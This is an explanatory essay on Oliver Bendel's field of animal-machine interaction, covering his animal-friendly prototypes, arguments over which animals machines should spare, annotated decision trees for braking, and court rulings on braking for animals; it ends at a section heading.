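# Oliver Bendel on animal-machine interaction and how robots, drones and cars should treat animals

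## What is animal-machine interaction, and how did Bendel develop it?

Animal-machine interaction (AMI) is a young field of research on how animals and machines such as robots, drones and vehicles encounter each other, and how people should design the machines with animals in mind. Its main advocate is Oliver Bendel, a philosopher of technology and professor at the School of Business of the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW). He has written about AMI for more than a decade, and his students have built small prototypes to illustrate it, including a vacuum cleaner meant to stop for ladybirds and a lawnmower meant to stop for hedgehogs.

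Most encounters between animals and machines are accidental, such as when a delivery robot passes a dog on the pavement, a combine harvester reaches a fawn lying in the crop, or a car comes upon a toad. More and more of these machines steer and stop on their own, often with nobody close enough to step in, so any consideration for the animal has to be built in beforehand.

### Machine ethics and the hedgehog

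Bendel came to animals from machine ethics, the study and design of machines that follow moral rules in their own decisions. A partly or fully autonomous machine with such rules is called a moral machine, though the term does not imply that the machine has a conscience or feelings. Bendel uses the term "simple moral machine" for one that follows a few rules in the standard situations it was built for. Animal ethics is a separate, older discipline that deals with humans' duties towards animals and animals' rights. Its arguments rely heavily on the capacity to suffer.

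A robot mower shows how animal ethics and machine ethics meet. If it runs at night while its owner is asleep, it can kill a young hedgehog that sits in its path and does not run away. Animal ethics explains why this matters, because the hedgehog can suffer and the mowing could have been done later. Machine ethics deals with how to make an unattended device act on that reason. One answer is to give the mower a camera that can recognise hedgehogs and a rule to stop the blades when it detects one. The result is a simple moral machine that protects one kind of animal in one situation.

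When Bendel began, few people were combining animal ethics with machine ethics. Bendel (2013), in *Considerations about the relationship between animal and machine ethics*, observed that machine ethics dealt almost exclusively with machines and humans, although a growing number of autonomous machines made decisions that affected animals. He classified the moral relations among humans, animals and machines, then considered how five kinds of machine might affect animals: chatbots and other software agents, service robots, animal-shaped robots, military drones and self-driving cars. Some of his examples are speculative, such as an on-screen agent that keeps a pet company, but the paper already includes the more practical idea of a vacuum robot that spares spiders. "Animal–machine interaction" is one of the paper's keywords, and Bendel ended by asking for it to have the same standing as human-machine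 interaction, with machine ethics and information ethics as parts or partners.

The neglect he complained of has continued, at least in research on vehicles. In *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of AutomotiveUI, a leading conference on how people interact with cars, for the word "animals". They found only papers that mentioned animals in passing or discussed anthropomorphism. They also gathered 45 papers that touched on animals and self-driving cars, drones or mobile robots. Nine studied the interactions empirically. The other 36 brought up animals in debates about ethics, policy or research directions, or only mentioned them.

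### Animals as users and animals in the way

Another field, animal-computer interaction, had taken up animals earlier. In *Animal-Computer Interaction (ACI)*, a manifesto written at the Open University in Britain, Clara Mancini (2011) argued that people had long involved animals with machines and computers but had seldom based the design on the animals' perspective. She wanted technology that improves animals' lives, helps them in the work people give them, and helps them and people understand each other better. Her examples include housing whose conditions the animals can change themselves and devices that working dogs can use to communicate with the people they assist.

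The manifesto adopted the user-centred approach of human-computer interaction, in which designers start from the user's needs and involve the user throughout. Mancini acknowledged that this is hard with animals because they cannot tell researchers what they need. She also wrote that researchers should work with a species only if the results are relevant to it, should obtain consent from whoever is legally responsible for the animal, and should let the animal leave at any time.

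This description does not fit a hedgehog in front of a mower well. The hedgehog has no task to perform with the mower and would gain nothing from a better control panel. The right to leave does not help it much either, because the mower moves toward it. AMI starts from cases like this one, in which the machine serves a human purpose and the animal happens to be there. *An Animal–Machine Interaction Perspective* (2026), on Bendel's website, explains the artwork for the 2026 ACI conference, in which a fox using a tablet stands for ACI and a robot in the fox's surroundings stands for AMI.

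In *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation* (2022), Bendel defined animal-machine interaction (AMI) as interaction and communication between animals and machines "via an interface", and the field as the design, evaluation and implementation of machines that interact with animals. The same review covers milking robots and automatic feeders, which animals use. By his lectures of November 2025 and June 2026, which his site summarises in *ACI 2026* (2026), the subject also included encounters with traditional devices, aircraft and farm machinery, as well as robots and AI systems.

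There is a good reason for the wider definition, since one based on an interface would exclude one of the most useful machines in the field. In Switzerland, volunteers fly drones with thermal cameras over meadows before mowing, to find fawns that lie still when danger approaches. *ACI 2026 Proceedings* (2026), on Bendel's site, calls this an excellent example of AMI but concedes that the animals do not interact directly with the technology. But if a fawn that never notices the drone counts as interacting with it, almost any machine near any animal qualifies, and the word "interaction" excludes very little.

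### From a keyword to a conference

Bendel dates his work on animal-machine interaction to 2012, and the 2013 paper is an early published statement of it. In 2014 he argued that cars, too, could spare small animals if they had suitable rules and sensors, and he produced several design studies of machines that nobody had yet built. One described LADYBIRD, a ladybird-friendly vacuum cleaner, and another described CLEANINGFISH, small robotic fish that would collect plastic from lakes and rivers. Bendel and a student looked into CLEANINGFISH in 2015 and decided against it because the fish could disturb aquatic life and would not collect enough plastic to be practical.

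The work moved to hardware in 2017, when three students built a prototype of LADYBIRD. *Towards animal-friendly machines*, published in the robotics journal *Paladyn* in August 2018, gave the programme its most usable phrase in its title. An animal-friendly machine is designed or altered to avoid disturbing, frightening, injuring or killing animals. Between June 2019 and January 2020, a second student team built HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a hedgehog-friendly mower. The 2022 review also covered other people's machines and sorted them all by whether they observe animals, respond to them or are designed to help them.

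Bendel's later work moves away from household appliances. Bendel and Zbinden (2024) reported in *The animal whisperer project* on AI-based apps that interpret an animal's body language and situation, and presented them at that year's ACI conference. Bendel (2025) turned to robots built for company and communication in *An investigation into the encounter between social robots and animals*, and asked which of the machines that animals meet should be called social robots.

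On his own count, Bendel and his students have produced 13 animal-related concepts and artifacts since 2012. His site divides them into three groups in an undated post, *13 Animal-Related Concepts and Artifacts*:

- animal- and nature-friendly concepts
- animal-friendly machines and systems, which he regards as forms of moral machines
- animal-inspired machines and systems, which replace animals or bring them closer to people

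The total includes both ideas and working devices, so it is a poor measure of how much has been built. The third group also fits awkwardly within AMI, because a robot that replaces an animal doesn't have to interact with one.

In 2026 Bendel set out to give animal-machine interaction (AMI) the usual features of a discipline. Springer Gabler published his first book on the field, *Tier-Maschine-Interaktion* ("Animal-Machine Interaction"), on April 20. It is a short introduction in German, with two figures, three tables and boxed definitions, and belongs to a series whose volumes run to 50 or 60 pages. *Introduction to Animal-Machine Interaction* (2026) translates the back-cover text, which describes AMI as both a discipline and a "research and application field". The book covers the settings in which animals and machines meet and coexist, the resulting opportunities and risks, and the prospects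 for science, business and politics.

Bendel explicitly argued for a new discipline on August 11 at the Robophilosophy conference in Dublin, a biennial meeting on the philosophy of social robotics. His paper, "Towards a Discipline of Animal-Machine Interaction", defines AMI as concerned with the design and governance of technologies that operate in relation to animals. It distinguishes AMI from neighbouring fields, assigns the development of animal-friendly systems to machine ethics, and discusses the benefits and risks of putting technology into animal habitats.

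Bendel's site has two versions of the abstract. The earlier one, in *The Discipline of Animal-Machine Interaction* (2026), gives examples of how machines can support animals' survival and well-being. In the version he presented, which appears in *More and More Animal-Friendly Machines* (2026), the machines "reduce negative impacts" and support survival only "in some cases", which is a smaller claim and easier to defend. Both versions end with the admission that the field must stay open to criticism and a change of direction.

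From December 2 to 5, Bendel hosted the 13th International Conference on Animal-Computer Interaction at the FHNW campus in Windisch. It was the conference's first edition in continental Europe, with Bendel as General Chair and Mancini as one of two Program Chairs. The call for papers explicitly invited work on AMI, and one workshop dealt with interaction between animals and AI-enabled robots. A Swiss fawn-rescue group used a thermal drone to find a heated plush fawn in a meadow. Bendel contributed a paper on how four-legged robots could protect wildlife, pets and farm animals, and on the harm the robots could do if companies made and deployed them at scale.

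In the keynotes, the ethicist Arianna Ferrari used robotic milking as one example of how an innovation can improve animal welfare without changing the underlying ethical assumptions. The lawyer Antoine Goetschel reminded the researchers that the Swiss constitution protects the dignity of animals, which limits even interventions meant to benefit them.

### Is AMI a discipline of its own?

Bendel describes AMI more cautiously elsewhere than in the title of his Dublin paper. His site says in *How to Treat Animals* that he "is trying to establish" AMI as a discipline, and in *AI Ethics and Animals* (2022) that he aims to complement ACI. The 2022 review calls the transitions between the two fields "fluid" because machines contain computers.

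The 2022 review's labels for its own examples show how fluid these categories are. It discusses twelve machines that observe animals or respond to them. Bendel places five under both ACI and AMI, including the fawn-finding drones and a system that stops wind turbines when birds approach. Five more get neither label, including his best-known prototypes, LADYBIRD and HAPPY HEDGEHOG, which he files under machine ethics. He places only two under AMI alone, a howling mechanical wolf that frightens animals away from Japanese rice fields and a robot sheepdog from what was probably a marketing video.

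ACI has been moving towards the same subject. Tran and colleagues quote a later paper by Mancini that asks ACI researchers to study the effects of technology that "does not necessarily target" animals, which is very nearly Bendel's complaint of 2013. They also cite Bendel's 2018 article, but describe their own study of cars, drones and robots as motivated by ACI and by design research that looks beyond humans. Schneiders, Benford and colleagues (2024), including Mancini, drew design lessons from a robot that shared a purpose-built enclosure with cats in *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans*. They hoped to prepare designers for encounters "intended or otherwise". On its conference page, ACI (2026) asks for the broadest possible reading of "interaction", including indirect and passive kinds, which would cover a mower running over a hedgehog.

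A separate name still has some merit. Tran and colleagues found the existing work scattered across disciplines and types of machine, and a common label could help people in robotics, road ecology and ethics find one another. Unlike Mancini's manifesto, AMI also makes writing moral rules into machines its central concern. These are good reasons for a research programme, but a discipline needs other people to take it up, and there is little evidence that they have. The claim that Bendel "has shaped the field" of AMI since 2012 appears on his own site and on the page of the conference he chaired.

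The clearest use of the term by anyone other than Bendel comes from two researchers at the Pratt Institute in New York. In *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare*, Zhang and Smith (2026) list "animal-machine interaction" as a keyword and present their study as a contribution to an "emerging" AMI agenda. They cite nothing by Bendel, which suggests that others can use the term without drawing on his work, but they published in the proceedings of his conference, which had called for AMI papers.

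Their experiment shows what AMI research can look like. Dogs tend to find a curved approach less threatening than a straight one, so Zhang and Smith tested whether a robot could calm a dog by swerving away from her. They used a wheeled robot 25 centimetres long and one young shepherd mix who already disliked delivery robots. The robot passed her six times, alternating between a straight path and one that swerved 60 centimetres away from her, the distance at which she first reacted. They then timed how long she took to accept a treat.

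| Pair of passes | Straight line | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 30 seconds | about 37 seconds |
| Second | about 12 seconds | about 22 seconds |
| Third | immediately | immediately |

Swerving made things worse. After the first swerve, the dog fled at speed, which she never did after a straight pass. Zhang and Smith suspect this was because their robot could turn only by stopping, pivoting and starting again, so it moved in jerks instead of a smooth arc. The swerving passes also lasted longer, about 15.6 seconds compared with 13.3, and that alone might explain some of her distress. The test used a toy-sized robot and only one dog, who lost interest by the third round, so the result cannot settle how delivery robots should drive. It does show that a plausible idea about what animals like can fail when a real machine carries it out.

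Zhang and Smith took the curved approach from research on dog behaviour. From human-robot interaction they took the idea of legible motion, which lets an observer tell early on what a robot is about to do. Such borrowing is normal for a new area, and Bendel expects AMI to build on ACI's results. For now, AMI has a short introduction by its founder and a place on the programme of another field's conference. It looks more like a branch of ACI with strong ties to machine ethics than a separate discipline.

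## Why should machines spare animals, and who decides which ones?

Bendel's main reason for sparing animals is that they can suffer. In the 2013 paper on animal and machine ethics, he called this capacity an important moral argument, though he did not defend it at length. He noted that it can support quite different conclusions, from farming that suits the species to a ban on animal farming.

Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), has spent decades making the argument that Bendel takes as given. Singer and Tse (2022) apply it to artificial intelligence in *AI ethics*. Vertebrates have nervous systems similar to those of humans and react to painful stimuli much as people do, and painkillers reduce the reaction. A being that feels pain has an interest in avoiding it, and for Singer and Tse that is enough to make some ways of treating the being wrong. Under their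 principle of equal consideration of similar interests, if a cut hurts an animal as much as it would hurt a person, the two pains count equally. They call it speciesism to discount the animal's pain because of its species. The principle does not make all lives equally valuable, since some animals may have a greater interest in staying alive than others.

Few people in AI ethics had written about this. Singer and Tse reviewed hundreds of papers and found only four that discussed the ethics of AI's effects on animals in general terms, including Bendel's 2018 article on animal-friendly machines. Two of 68 published statements of AI principles extended to "sentient beings".

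### Duties without liability

In 2013, Bendel added machines to the distinction between subjects and objects of morality. A subject can act rightly or wrongly, and an object can be treated rightly or wrongly. Humans are both. Animals are only objects. A wolf that bites a hiker does nothing immoral, but a hiker who tortures a wolf does. Autonomous machines count as subjects, at least within machine ethics, because they make decisions that matter morally. Bendel noted that people dispute whether machines can also be objects. His scheme assumes they are not, so a machine can wrong an animal but cannot itself be wronged.

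Bendel's example of a relation between two parties is a drone that shoots an animal because it mistakes the animal for a human. He treats the case as a matter for both machine ethics and animal ethics, even though no person is harmed. The example is grim because better image recognition would spare the animal but also make the drone better at killing people.

When a relation has three parties, the order in which they are named shows their roles. In a machine–animal–human relation, for example, a self-driving car runs over a blind man's guide dog, leaving the man disoriented. The car acts, the dog is harmed directly, and the man lives with the consequences. Even someone who cared nothing for dogs would object to this accident on the man's behalf. Bendel's scheme separates the two harms, so that the dog's death counts as more than damage to its owner, but it doesn't help anyone weigh one harm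 against the other.

The same is true of his examples from war, where a drone fires at a wanted dictator and also kills a few chickens. Bendel observed that people widely accept the killing of animals in an attack, and that an attacker will hardly consider an animal in the way. Swarms of drones would make such deaths more likely, and even a drone that never fires can disturb birds by its noise or presence. He wanted military machines to recognise animals as worthy of protection. He also imagined machines that would refuse an order to kill if carrying it out would kill too many people or animals.

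Somebody should presumably answer for such a machine's mistakes. Bendel wrote that machines, like animals, cannot bear liability but can have duties "in a certain sense", meaning that when they make moral decisions, they have to make them in a certain way. People cannot sue a machine, but they can tell it that their own failure led it to make a mistake, and help it do better. He also thought it would be hard to blame an individual programmer or client for a system that learns. A duty in this sense seems to be little more than a standard by which people can judge and correct the machine. This standard is useful to an engineer, but it leaves nobody answerable when a machine kills a hedgehog.

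Singer and Tse assign the responsibility mainly to developers and designers. Animals cannot report what a machine did to them, and often no human sees it, so they want the machine itself to detect, record and report the harm it causes. A mower, for example, would record the hedgehogs it injured. They want the reports to go to regulators, scientists and animal protection organisations as well as developers, because developers may have too little incentive to act on them. They admit that this is difficult, since developers would have to foresee many kinds of harm and keep checking the data for others.

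### Rights that hold against humans

In 2021 Bendel went beyond the argument from suffering and supported a popular initiative to write basic rights for non-human primates into the constitution of the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt. The animal-law foundation Tier im Recht (2022) pointed out in *TIR supports the people's initiative "Basic Rights for Primates"* that existing law let people use and kill these animals if they followed the minimum requirements of animal welfare legislation. Voters rejected the initiative in February 2022.

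Bendel wanted more than the initiative proposed. "I am for human rights for humans and for animal rights for animals," he said in a statement published on his site in *Basic Rights for Primates*. He would give the rights to life and physical integrity to all primates, other mammals, reptiles and amphibians. These rights would protect animals only from humans, so a badger that ate a hedgehog would not violate them. They would presumably also cover machines that humans build and switch on, since otherwise people could evade them by having machines do the harm.

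Bendel's list does not include birds or fish. *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (Coghlan and Parker, 2023) cites a 2012 declaration by scientists that mammals, birds and octopuses have the neurological basis for consciousness, and recent studies suggesting that fish can feel pain. Bendel was writing a short statement for a campaign and may not have meant the list to be complete. But if rights rest on the capacity to suffer, it is hard to see why lizards should have them but not crows.

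A right to life also forbids painless killing, but an argument based only on suffering may not. Coghlan and Parker note that some philosophers deny that death itself harms an animal, while others think it can severely harm an animal by taking away a good future. Singer and Tse suggest that a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting an animal should kill it instantly instead of leaving it fatally injured. The right to life and the argument from suffering lead to the same conclusion in that case, because the animal dies either way. They could lead to different conclusions about a mower that killed hedgehogs before they felt anything.

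### Is it easier to rank animals than people?

A machine that spares some animals and not others has to rank them. Bendel argued in *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016) that this is much easier than ranking people. If a car's brakes fail and it must hit either an old person or a young one, almost any rule for choosing will lead to a moral dilemma. He thought few people would object to a car that gave priority to certain animal species if this saved lives or protected a species. Bendel repeated in *LADYBIRD* (2017) that judging animals by size, appearance or species is "much less problematic" than judging humans.

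He is probably right that fewer people would object, but that does not make the ranking fair to the animals, which cannot object. Singer and Tse tested Delphi, a research model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments, and found that it rated killing a dog, a cat or a fish as wrong but killing a chicken, a pig, a cow or a shrimp as okay. Differences in the capacity to suffer do not explain why a pig should rank below a cat. Apart from the fish, the ranking reflects which animals English-speaking people eat and which they keep as pets. Singer and Tse expect commercial designers who write moral rules for machines to build in the same mainstream values.

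Bendel anticipated part of this criticism in 2016, when he wrote that many people would rather drive over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten, and that designers should not ignore such feelings. But he saw a chance for a more rational debate, since ugly animals, rare ones and those an ecosystem needs deserve protection too.

His criteria have little to do with suffering, however. Size matters for a vacuum cleaner because a cat does not fit into it, and for a car because hitting a deer can injure the passengers. Rarity matters for the survival of a species, but a rare toad feels no more pain than a common one. Coghlan and Parker apply their notion of harm only to individual animals, and note that what is bad for a species need not be bad for its members. The designer of a machine that favours rare animals therefore needs conservation as a second reason, and has to decide what the machine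 does when conservation conflicts with preventing suffering. Bendel did not settle this in either paper. He said that his moral assumptions were meant to illustrate a method and did not have to be sound or widely shared.

### The owner's morality

In the 2017 paper, Bendel also argued that in many situations in the house and garden, only the morality of the residents and owners counts. He was replying to critics of machine ethics, who often say that a moral machine would need a global ethics and that any attempt to build one must therefore fail. The vacuum cleaner does what its owner would do, and the owner bought it for that purpose. Devices could be sold like fair-trade and organic products, with labels and certificates describing what they do, and customers could have them modified. Some people use a vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders, woodlice and flies, and a machine that did not spare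 these animals would suit them. Bendel admitted that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach. His 2013 example of an animal-friendly vacuum cleaner was one that spares spiders.

This works as a reply to the critics, because a company can sell a hedgehog-friendly mower without waiting for everyone to agree on ethics. It is much weaker as an account of who *should* decide, and it fits badly with the rights Bendel endorsed four years later. He does not compare the two positions in these texts, so the criticism that they conflict is not his own.

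A right to life binds even people who would prefer to ignore it. If a hedgehog has such a right, the owner of a mower cannot remove it by buying a cheaper model. Fair trade is a poor comparison because its customers choose to do more than the law requires, while a basic right is supposed to set the minimum. The law already overrides the owner's morality in some cases. For example, someone who thinks a cat's pain is unimportant is still not free to torture the cat. *Seen but overlooked*, a 2026 paper on animals in AI ethics, cites the animal welfare laws of many countries as evidence that animals' interests count to some extent, even though people disagree about animals' moral status.

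The conflict is narrower than it first looks, because Bendel's 2021 list of animals does not include insects. He could consistently let the owner decide about ladybirds and spiders while requiring every mower to stop for hedgehogs, toads and lizards, and that would be a fairly attractive position. But the 2017 paper does not take it. That paper applies its claim to gardens as well as houses, and even discusses snakes and lizards that have escaped from a terrarium. Bendel may have changed his mind by 2021.

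In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) reject the idea that disagreement about animals is a reason to stay neutral. They argue that a disputed moral view can still be correct, and that respecting other people's beliefs does not require silence when a third party faces serious harm. But they accept that an organisation may choose a moderate rule over the right one because more people will support it.

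Singer and Tse make a similar concession to the market. Few people would buy a self-driving car that wouldn't go anywhere it might hit a small animal, so more ethical manufacturers would lose out to less ethical ones. They conclude that AI ethics for commercial products "cannot get too far ahead" of customers' views. But they treat customers' preferences as a limit on what a manufacturer can achieve, while Bendel lets those preferences determine which rule a household machine follows. Singer and Tse call it morally indefensible for carmakers not to use technology that could spare many animals with little burden on humans. They also worry about delay, because once people accept that self-driving cars hit animals as often as human drivers do, that norm may be hard to change.

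### Do insects count?

In 2013 Bendel warned that formulas based on economic interests might lead a car to harm an animal rather than damage itself. In 2016 he exempted insects and molluscs from his own model of an animal-friendly car because braking for them would be uneconomical and would severely limit driving. He did not claim that they cannot suffer. Coghlan and Parker say insect sentience is still debated, and Singer and Tse think it is hard to rule out. Molluscs also include octopuses, which a car is unlikely to encounter but which Singer and Tse find it hard to believe are not conscious.

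The exemption for insects is a problem for an ethics based on suffering, though Bendel does not discuss it in those terms. If insects cannot suffer, the exemption is easy to justify, but suffering then gives no reason to build a vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds. The 2017 paper relies heavily on other reasons: many people like ladybirds, some think they bring luck, and they eat aphids. If insects can suffer, the vacuum cleaner makes sense, but the exemption then lets cars kill great numbers of animals that can suffer for the sake of mobility.

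One way to reconcile the designs of the two machines is to spare any animal that might suffer whenever doing so causes little disruption. Stopping a vacuum cleaner delays the cleaning by a few minutes, whereas a car that stopped for every gnat would hardly move in summer. This rule would not justify the exception for spiders, since stopping for a spider is no more disruptive than stopping for a ladybird.

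Large numbers of animals complicate the rule. On Christmas Island and in parts of Cuba and Colombia, tens or even hundreds of millions of crabs can appear on the roads during their migrations, and a short drive may kill or injure hundreds. Singer and Tse think this is reason enough for a self-driving car to refuse to drive over them, even if doing so is legal and crabs are less certain to be sentient than vertebrates. The same reasoning could rule out driving through areas full of insects, but Singer and Tse ask less of cars there, partly because of the market and partly because cameras barely detect such small animals and the car may have under a second to decide. They would start with animals that are easy to identify. In practice this comes close to Bendel's exemption, but they admit it falls short of what ethics might require.

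Coghlan and Parker offer a way to classify such cases. They adapt a scheme by the animal welfare scientist David Fraser and divide the harms that AI can do to animals into five kinds:

- intentional harm that is illegal or that society condemns, such as poachers hacking into the tracking data of protected animals
- intentional harm that is legal or that society accepts, such as closer confinement on AI-managed farms
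- unintentional direct harm, such as a malfunction in a farm's automated systems
- unintentional indirect harm, such as habitat loss caused by AI's energy use and electronic waste
- foregone benefits, when nobody develops or uses AI that would have helped animals

If a car runs over a lizard because its designers never thought about lizards, the harm is unintentional. But *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* classifies the harm as intentional and accepted if the car was programmed to ignore small animals for speed or efficiency. Bendel writes down the exemption and the reason for it, so it is clearly a decision and not an oversight. This makes his car look worse in the classification, but it also gives critics something specific to object to.

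The fifth heading in Coghlan and Parker's framework bears on Bendel's market argument. Under that heading, a manufacturer that could add a hedgehog-detecting camera to its mowers but doesn't has plausibly harmed hedgehogs, whereas on Bendel's account it may simply be serving different customers. The framework does not settle which view is right, because Coghlan and Parker deliberately leave open how much animals matter.

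### Better treatment for the same purpose

At the 2026 ACI conference, Arianna Ferrari argued that better welfare can leave the underlying ethical assumptions unquestioned. She discussed milking robots and enrichment for laboratory animals, according to the summary in *An Animal–Machine Interaction Perspective*. A more interesting cage may give a laboratory mouse a better life, but the mouse is still kept for the experiment.

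Ferrari did not name Bendel when making this point, but it applies to his machines. In 2013 Bendel conceded that ethical reasoning might lead to the conclusion that nobody should use military drones, but he placed that conclusion outside machine ethics. The field as he defined it is largely about reducing the harm a machine does while taking its purpose for granted. Designing a mower to stop for hedgehogs leaves open whether anyone needs to mow at night, or whether there should be fewer machines outdoors.

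Bendel's views as an animal ethicist are far more radical than his machines. Taken literally, a right to life for all mammals would forbid people to slaughter pigs and cattle, and no change to a milking robot could end that slaughter. Singer and Tse see the same gap between ethics and technology in factory farming, which kills more than 70 billion mammals and birds a year. AI may detect disease in these animals earlier, but Singer and Tse expect competing producers to use the better monitoring to crowd more animals together. If AI also makes production cheaper, it could prolong an industry that they consider morally wrong.

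## How would a car, drone, vacuum cleaner or mower decide what to do about an animal?

Once a manufacturer has decided which animals its machine should spare, it has to turn that decision into instructions. Bendel's method is the annotated decision tree, a chart of yes/no questions that lead to an action, with the reasons for each question written beside it. Decision trees were already common in economics and computer science, but designers had rarely used them for moral machines.

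### How to build a tree

In his 2016 paper, Bendel starts a decision tree by choosing a machine and one of its tasks. Each task needs its own tree because a machine such as a self-driving car faces too many moral situations for one, but braking for animals is manageable. The designer then sets a goal, such as saving lives or avoiding injuries, lists the actions the machine can take, and finally writes the questions it has to answer. A robot vacuum cleaner first checks whether anything is in its path. If so, it checks whether the thing is an animal, and then how big it is.

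A photo drone that Bendel modelled in 2015 shows why it helps to list the actions early. The drone is meant to photograph plants and animals. It can take no picture, take one from a great height, or take pictures from different heights, so the questions only have to determine which of these three to choose. If a person is below, the drone takes no picture. It can photograph plants from close up, on the assumption that drones hardly affect them. It has to avoid birds in flight and take no close-ups of them. *Toward animal-friendly robots*, a press release from the publisher De Gruyter, adds that the drone photographs skittish animals only from a suitable height.

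Every tree must include moral reasons, and the designer can add economic and safety reasons. A question about deer could have all three, since braking saves the deer, the bodywork and possibly the passengers. A reason can also suggest a question that the designer had not thought of. Bendel considers 10 to 20 questions manageable, partly because they still fit on a screen. Each question must be unambiguous and answerable from the machine's sensor data. Finally, the designer checks the whole tree for loops, dead ends and other errors.

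The written reasons don't affect how the machine runs. A vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds because they eat aphids behaves the same as one that stops because its owner thinks they bring luck. The reasons help programmers justify the rules, and Bendel suggested in 2017 that manufacturers could print the reasons in the manual. In an interview for Digital Trends' *Swiss researcher offers blueprints for animal-friendly autonomous machines*, he said that the trees make moral assumptions explicit. This is an advantage over a rule that appears only in code, but although designers must give a reason, the method doesn't require it to be a good one.

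### A car that brakes for hedgehogs

The main example in the 2016 paper is Robocar, which began as a design study in 2014. The car checks its lane for objects less than 40 metres away. If it detects a person, it makes an emergency stop. Its response to an animal depends on the species. It avoids hitting larger animals, takes special care with rare ones, and does not brake for insects or molluscs. It brakes for inanimate objects big enough to damage it or endanger the passengers. Bendel mentions that a nail can also do considerable damage, but he accepts some such gaps to keep the decision tree manageable. The tree deals only with braking, so it leaves out harder cases in which a car swerves around one animal and hits another.

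Bendel noted that a formula should replace the fixed 40 metres, which may be too short at high speeds and too long at low ones. In the basic formula, a car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. The table uses assumed decelerations of 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a slippery one.

| Speed | Dry road (8 m/s²) | Slippery road (4 m/s²) |
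|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 24 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 96 m |

Doubling a car's speed quadruples its braking distance. At 100 km/h on a dry road, a car that began to brake 40 metres from a hedgehog would still be doing about 41 km/h when it reached the animal. At 50 km/h it would stop with 28 metres to spare, so it could have delayed braking to see whether the hedgehog got out of the way.

These figures leave out the time the car needs to recognise the animal and apply the brakes. A half-second delay adds 7 metres at 50 km/h and 14 metres at 100 km/h. At the higher speed, the car would therefore have to recognise a hedgehog from about 62 metres away, where an adult 23 centimetres long looks less than half as wide as the full moon. A better formula makes the tree more accurate, but it also shows that the tree needs sensors that can recognise small animals at this distance.

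Nobody has built Robocar. De Gruyter's press release lists the self-driving car among several "prototypes", but Bendel calls it "purely conceptual" in *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation*. He presented the idea to carmakers including Daimler and Audi, and got the impression that they regarded the killing of small animals as collateral damage. As far as he knew, they announced no work on the problem afterwards. This is only his account, but it is consistent with how he described existing cars in 2022. He wrote that some modern cars, such as the Tesla Model S and the Mercedes S-Class, brake for large animals to prevent damage to the car and injury to the people inside, risks that small animals don't pose.

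Bendel suggests that, besides braking, a car could save even a medium-sized animal by passing over it with its wheels on either side, perhaps after a slight swerve. The S-Class can already raise its body by 8 centimetres before a side impact to protect its occupants, and he thinks carmakers could use the same mechanism to give an animal more room.

### May a car brake for a fox?

Bendel also mentions a legal obstacle, "the ban on braking for small animals", though he adds that the law varies by country. In Switzerland, where he works, the highest court had rejected a strict version of this ban decades earlier.

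The case, *BGE 115 IV 248* (1989) of the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland, began when a woman braked sharply at about 60 km/h for two animals crossing the road and the car behind ran into hers. She thought the animals were foxes, while the other driver said he had seen only a mouse. The lower courts fined her 60 francs and held that she should not have braked fully for either. The Supreme Court overturned the decision, finding that requiring drivers to drive on when vertebrates appear is incompatible with respect for animal life, and that keeping a safe distance is mainly the duty of the driver behind. The court supported its view of animals as fellow creatures by citing a commentary by Antoine Goetschel, the lawyer who spoke at Bendel's conference 37 years later.

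Other courts have been less generous to animals. AG Pfaffenhofen (2022), a local court in Bavaria, Germany, ruled against a woman who had braked to a halt for a fox and been hit from behind. The other driver's insurer had already paid two-thirds of her damages, and the court refused her the rest. It held that she should have known not to brake fully for a fox, particularly since, by her own account, it never ran onto the road.

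Austria's supreme court, the OGH, has held since a 1978 case involving a cat that drivers may have to run over a small animal if sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. It later decided that a dog is not a small animal. It also made an exception for several pheasants crossing together, because hitting them could seriously damage the car.

The main concern in these cases is the driver behind. The Swiss traffic rule at issue allows sudden braking when no vehicle is following, and Bendel proposes that an animal-friendly braking system work only when there is hardly any traffic. This would remove most of the legal conflict but leave animals unprotected on busy roads.

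A court might be less lenient with a self-driving car than with the Swiss driver. The Swiss court relied partly on human limits, reasoning that braking is a natural reaction to a sudden obstacle and that a driver watching the road ahead cannot be expected to check the mirror first. A car with rear-facing sensors can monitor the traffic behind it all the time, so a court could reasonably expect it to take that traffic into account.

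### Uncertain sensors and thin ethics

In the 2016 paper, Bendel grants that philosophers could object to his method's lack of ethical theory, since the trees do not follow an ethics of duties, consequences or any other kind, and a designer may work with a layperson's understanding of morality. He replies that the trees' simplicity makes moral machines seem practicable and less frightening, and that designers can put fuller arguments in a separate document, though he concedes that this would make the model harder to take in. His reply is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner but weaker for a car, where designers would have to explain in the extra document why a toad's life is worth some risk to the driver behind.

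Uncertain sensing is a more serious problem, because yes/no questions leave no good way to answer "probably a hedgehog". At one point Bendel writes that a machine "has no problem" determining an animal's size, species and rarity. But he also asks what happens when measurements are uncertain, conditions are difficult or people deliberately fool the sensors, and he leaves these questions to future research.

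Bendel suggests Bayesian networks, which work with probabilities, as an alternative. In a simple version of the idea, the machine would stop whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that an animal is in the way, *H* is the harm of hitting it and *C* is the harm or delay caused by stopping. For a mower, stopping takes a few minutes, so even a small chance of a hedgehog is enough reason to stop. For a car with a lorry close behind, *C* is much higher. Somebody still has to decide how large *H* is for a hedgehog or a toad, and that judgement is easier to overlook when it is expressed as a number than as a written reason.

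The moral part of the program can also conflict with the part that operates the machine. Bendel asks what should happen then, but says only that future work must fit the decision trees into an overall architecture. The designer of a small mower could give priority to any command to stop the blades, but a rule like that is too simple for a car, because a sudden stop may be the most dangerous thing it can do.

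### LADYBIRD and HAPPY HEDGEHOG

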